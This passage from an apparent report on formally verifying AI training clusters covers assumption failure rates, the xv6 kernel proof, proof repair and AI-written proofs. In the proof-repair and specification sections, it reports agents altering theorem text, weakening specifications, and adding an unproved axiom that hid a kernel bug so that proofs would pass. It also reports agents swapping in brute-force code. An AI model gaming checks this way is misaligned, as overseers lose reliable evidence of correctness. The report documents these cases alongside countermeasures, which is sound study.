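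0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94,

or about 94%. A real cluster relies on many more. With 50 such assumptions, the chance falls to about 61%.

The assumptions behind the proofs are not independent, because one event can break several of them. An attacker who steals an administrator's account may be able to change the access policy, the firewall and the IOMMU settings. A flaw in one processor model affects every server that uses it, and two proofs based on the same faulty hardware description are both wrong.

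If the company needs six assumptions to hold and each has a 1% chance of failing, whether the failures coincide makes little difference to the total. The chance that all six hold is 94% if failures never coincide and 99% if they always do. Dependence matters much more for backup defences. Suppose a thief has to defeat both the hypervisor and the encryption of the checkpoint, and each fails with a probability of 1%. The probability that both fail is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but 1% if they always happen together, for example because one stolen account defeats both.

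Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and attackers look for the assumption most likely to be false. A list of the assumptions, with a named person responsible for checking each, is therefore more useful to the company than an overall percentage.

### Attempts at an end-to-end proof

Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end proof for a training cluster or announced an attempt at one. The xv6 theorem is probably the closest result in method, since it extends from power-on to the text a user sees. But it covers a single computer with no GPU, its machine model has a disk and serial ports but no network card, and it doesn't cover noninterference.

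The theorem covers untrusted code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6 that blocks certain system calls, and the theorem implies that a program inside it can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already open to it. But after a user runs such a program, the theorem doesn't restrict what appears on the console until the next restart, because the program may still be running and could display a fake command prompt. Sandbox output in a training cluster poses the same problem, because it may be meant to mislead whoever reads it.

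The closest proposal for data centers is RAND's inference facility, which has not been built and excludes training. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training processes as a direction for future research. It also predicts that useful assurance will combine hardware, cryptography and outside measurements, each with its own trust assumptions. The result would be a structured argument supported by several kinds of evidence, which is weaker than a single theorem but more realistic for a system that includes guards and locked doors.

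A company could begin with much less than a proof. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, a set of slides on the US Department of War's strategy for formal methods, proposes five levels of assurance:

1. an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture
2. a description of the valid inputs at every interface
3. evidence of memory safety
4. models, with proofs of stated properties
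5. full specifications, with proofs of security against a defined attacker

The first two levels would already be useful to a training company, because a list of components and interfaces shows which connections need an argument. Making the list could also reveal a forgotten connection before anyone wrote a proof.

### Repairing proofs after a change

Training software changes constantly, so the effort of keeping a proof valid may matter more than the effort of writing it. The xv6 proof seems even more fragile than seL4's because it concerns the compiled kernel. Any change to the source code can move functions to new addresses and change the instructions the proof refers to. In practice, an AI agent repaired all the proofs within several hours each time the researchers changed and recompiled the kernel. Rebuilding and checking everything then takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

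Dividing a proof into small parts makes it easier to repair. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The engine's developers compile every code generator as a separate function, so changing one function mostly requires rechecking only that function's proof.

Changing a specification takes longer than repairing a proof, because every proof that relies on the specification may need attention. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this the slowest part of their work. While proving the theorem about echo, they repeatedly found that a system call's specification was too weak, and each round of revision took about an hour. It helped to have several agents criticise a design before any tried to prove it.

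Automatic repair also creates a new risk, because an agent can make a proof succeed by changing what it proves. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested five repair methods on 12 failed Isabelle proofs, running each method three times per proof. Isabelle accepted the final candidate in 144 of the 180 runs, but in six of these the language model had altered text it was not supposed to touch, leaving 138 valid repairs. All six came from methods that let the model edit the whole file over several rounds. When the model could edit only the body of the proof, it made valid repairs in 29 of 36 runs with no violations, compared with 31 of 36 for the matching whole-file method. The restriction seems worth two fewer repairs, because it prevents the model from changing the theorem.

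The xv6 researchers adopted a similar rule after agents weakened specifications to make the proofs easier. They put each function's specification and proof in separate files and made clear which files an agent could change. In another case, an agent that could not prove a function correct modified the kernel and added an unproved axiom, which hid a real bug. The project's automatic build therefore reports every axiom the final theorem depends on.

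### What AI-written proofs achieved

Late in 2025, Cook said on The Cognitive Revolution that generative AI was already very good at helping to find proofs, which a conventional checker could then verify. Systems software was still difficult. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026), two language models failed to prove a theorem from seL4 about swapping two capabilities, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

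By the autumn, agents were proving whole libraries and a kernel:

| Software | Reported effort | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in Signal | 11.4 hours and $467 | Top-level contracts and a trusted library |
| Cryptographic code written in Rust | A few dollars per line | Review of the theorem statements |
| xv6 kernel and several programs | 102 days | Overall plan, abstractions and much of the specification work |
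| Signal's compiled encryption library | Four weeks | Review of every specification |

The first row comes from *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), whose system left the library's executable code unchanged. Its proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions. The second row comes from *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), which estimates the average cost of verifying from scratch and reports that this cost varied a lot by algorithm and model.

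seL4's original proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The xv6 proof took 102 days for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and it includes boot code, several cores and the compiled binary, all of which seL4's original proof left out. The comparison is imperfect because later seL4 proofs also cover confidentiality. The agents' proofs are also much longer. The part about the xv6 kernel has about 109 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with seL4's 23. *SafeJIT*'s ratio rose from 45 to 75 as its developers added features that made the engine faster.

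Google DeepMind announced the Signal proof in November 2026. Its agents worked on a compiled version for Arm processors and wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the researchers reintroduced two previously fixed bugs, and the system proved each faulty version insecure. The proof still relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, according to Libnanews' *Signal*, and it assumes that the low-level cryptographic components meet their contracts.

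### Would cheap proofs make a verified cluster feasible?

The release gate's approval program is the most obvious candidate for cheap proofs. The program is small, its main rule fits in a sentence, and the cryptographic code it needs resembles code that agents have already verified. At a few dollars per line, proving a 5,000-line program might cost between $10,000 and $25,000, far less than a person-year of expert work. Encrypted links may be another early candidate. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up connections for WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypting network traffic.

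Verifying larger components also no longer looks obviously impossible, though it would be an enormous undertaking. At the xv6 kernel's ratio of proof to code, a proof for the two million lines of Linux and KVM that SeKVM's developers left unverified would have over 200 million lines, about 30 times as many as the Signal proof. At the AViD workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper verification could play a major role in eliminating vulnerabilities from software and hardware.

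Verification is difficult partly because somebody has to specify what to prove. DeepMind's researchers, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, say that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and most of their effort went into specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a verification benchmark, at a median cost of about a dollar each. The verifier's developers don't yet know how much of this success will carry over to customers' software, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

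A specification can also be wrong in a way that makes the proof easier. The xv6 project once had a theorem that files would survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. It was true but useless for showing what happens after a crash. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether the work was finished.

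Leaving out a requirement can be just as harmful. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents could choose the code they would verify, included a task to find the lowest-cost way to match two sets of items. The reference solution used an efficient algorithm that is hard to reason about. Several agents replaced it with code that tries every possible matching, which is easier to prove correct but has to check about 2.4 × 10^18 matchings for 20 items on each side. The specification allowed this because it required the right answer but set no limit on running time.

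Hardware models are the other bottleneck. While proving xv6 correct, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the RISC-V model they were relying on. A processor records in the page table that a program has used a page. In the faulty model, one core could write this record after another core had removed the page's entry, which would bring the old mapping back. The model's developers agreed that this was a mistake. Attempting the proof exposed it, but a mistake that made the proof easier might have gone unnoticed.

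The researchers therefore compared their model with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They proved that the model could produce every result they observed in the tests. These tests can reveal real hardware behaviour that the model leaves out, but only if they trigger it.

Verifying GPU code in its compiled form would let outsiders work without Nvidia's source code, but they would still need the hardware documentation that Nvidia doesn't publish. Size is another obstacle, since the 34-megabyte firmware file from 2021 is about 800 times as large as the compiled xv6 kernel. Proofs that take less work would therefore help Nvidia more than its customers.
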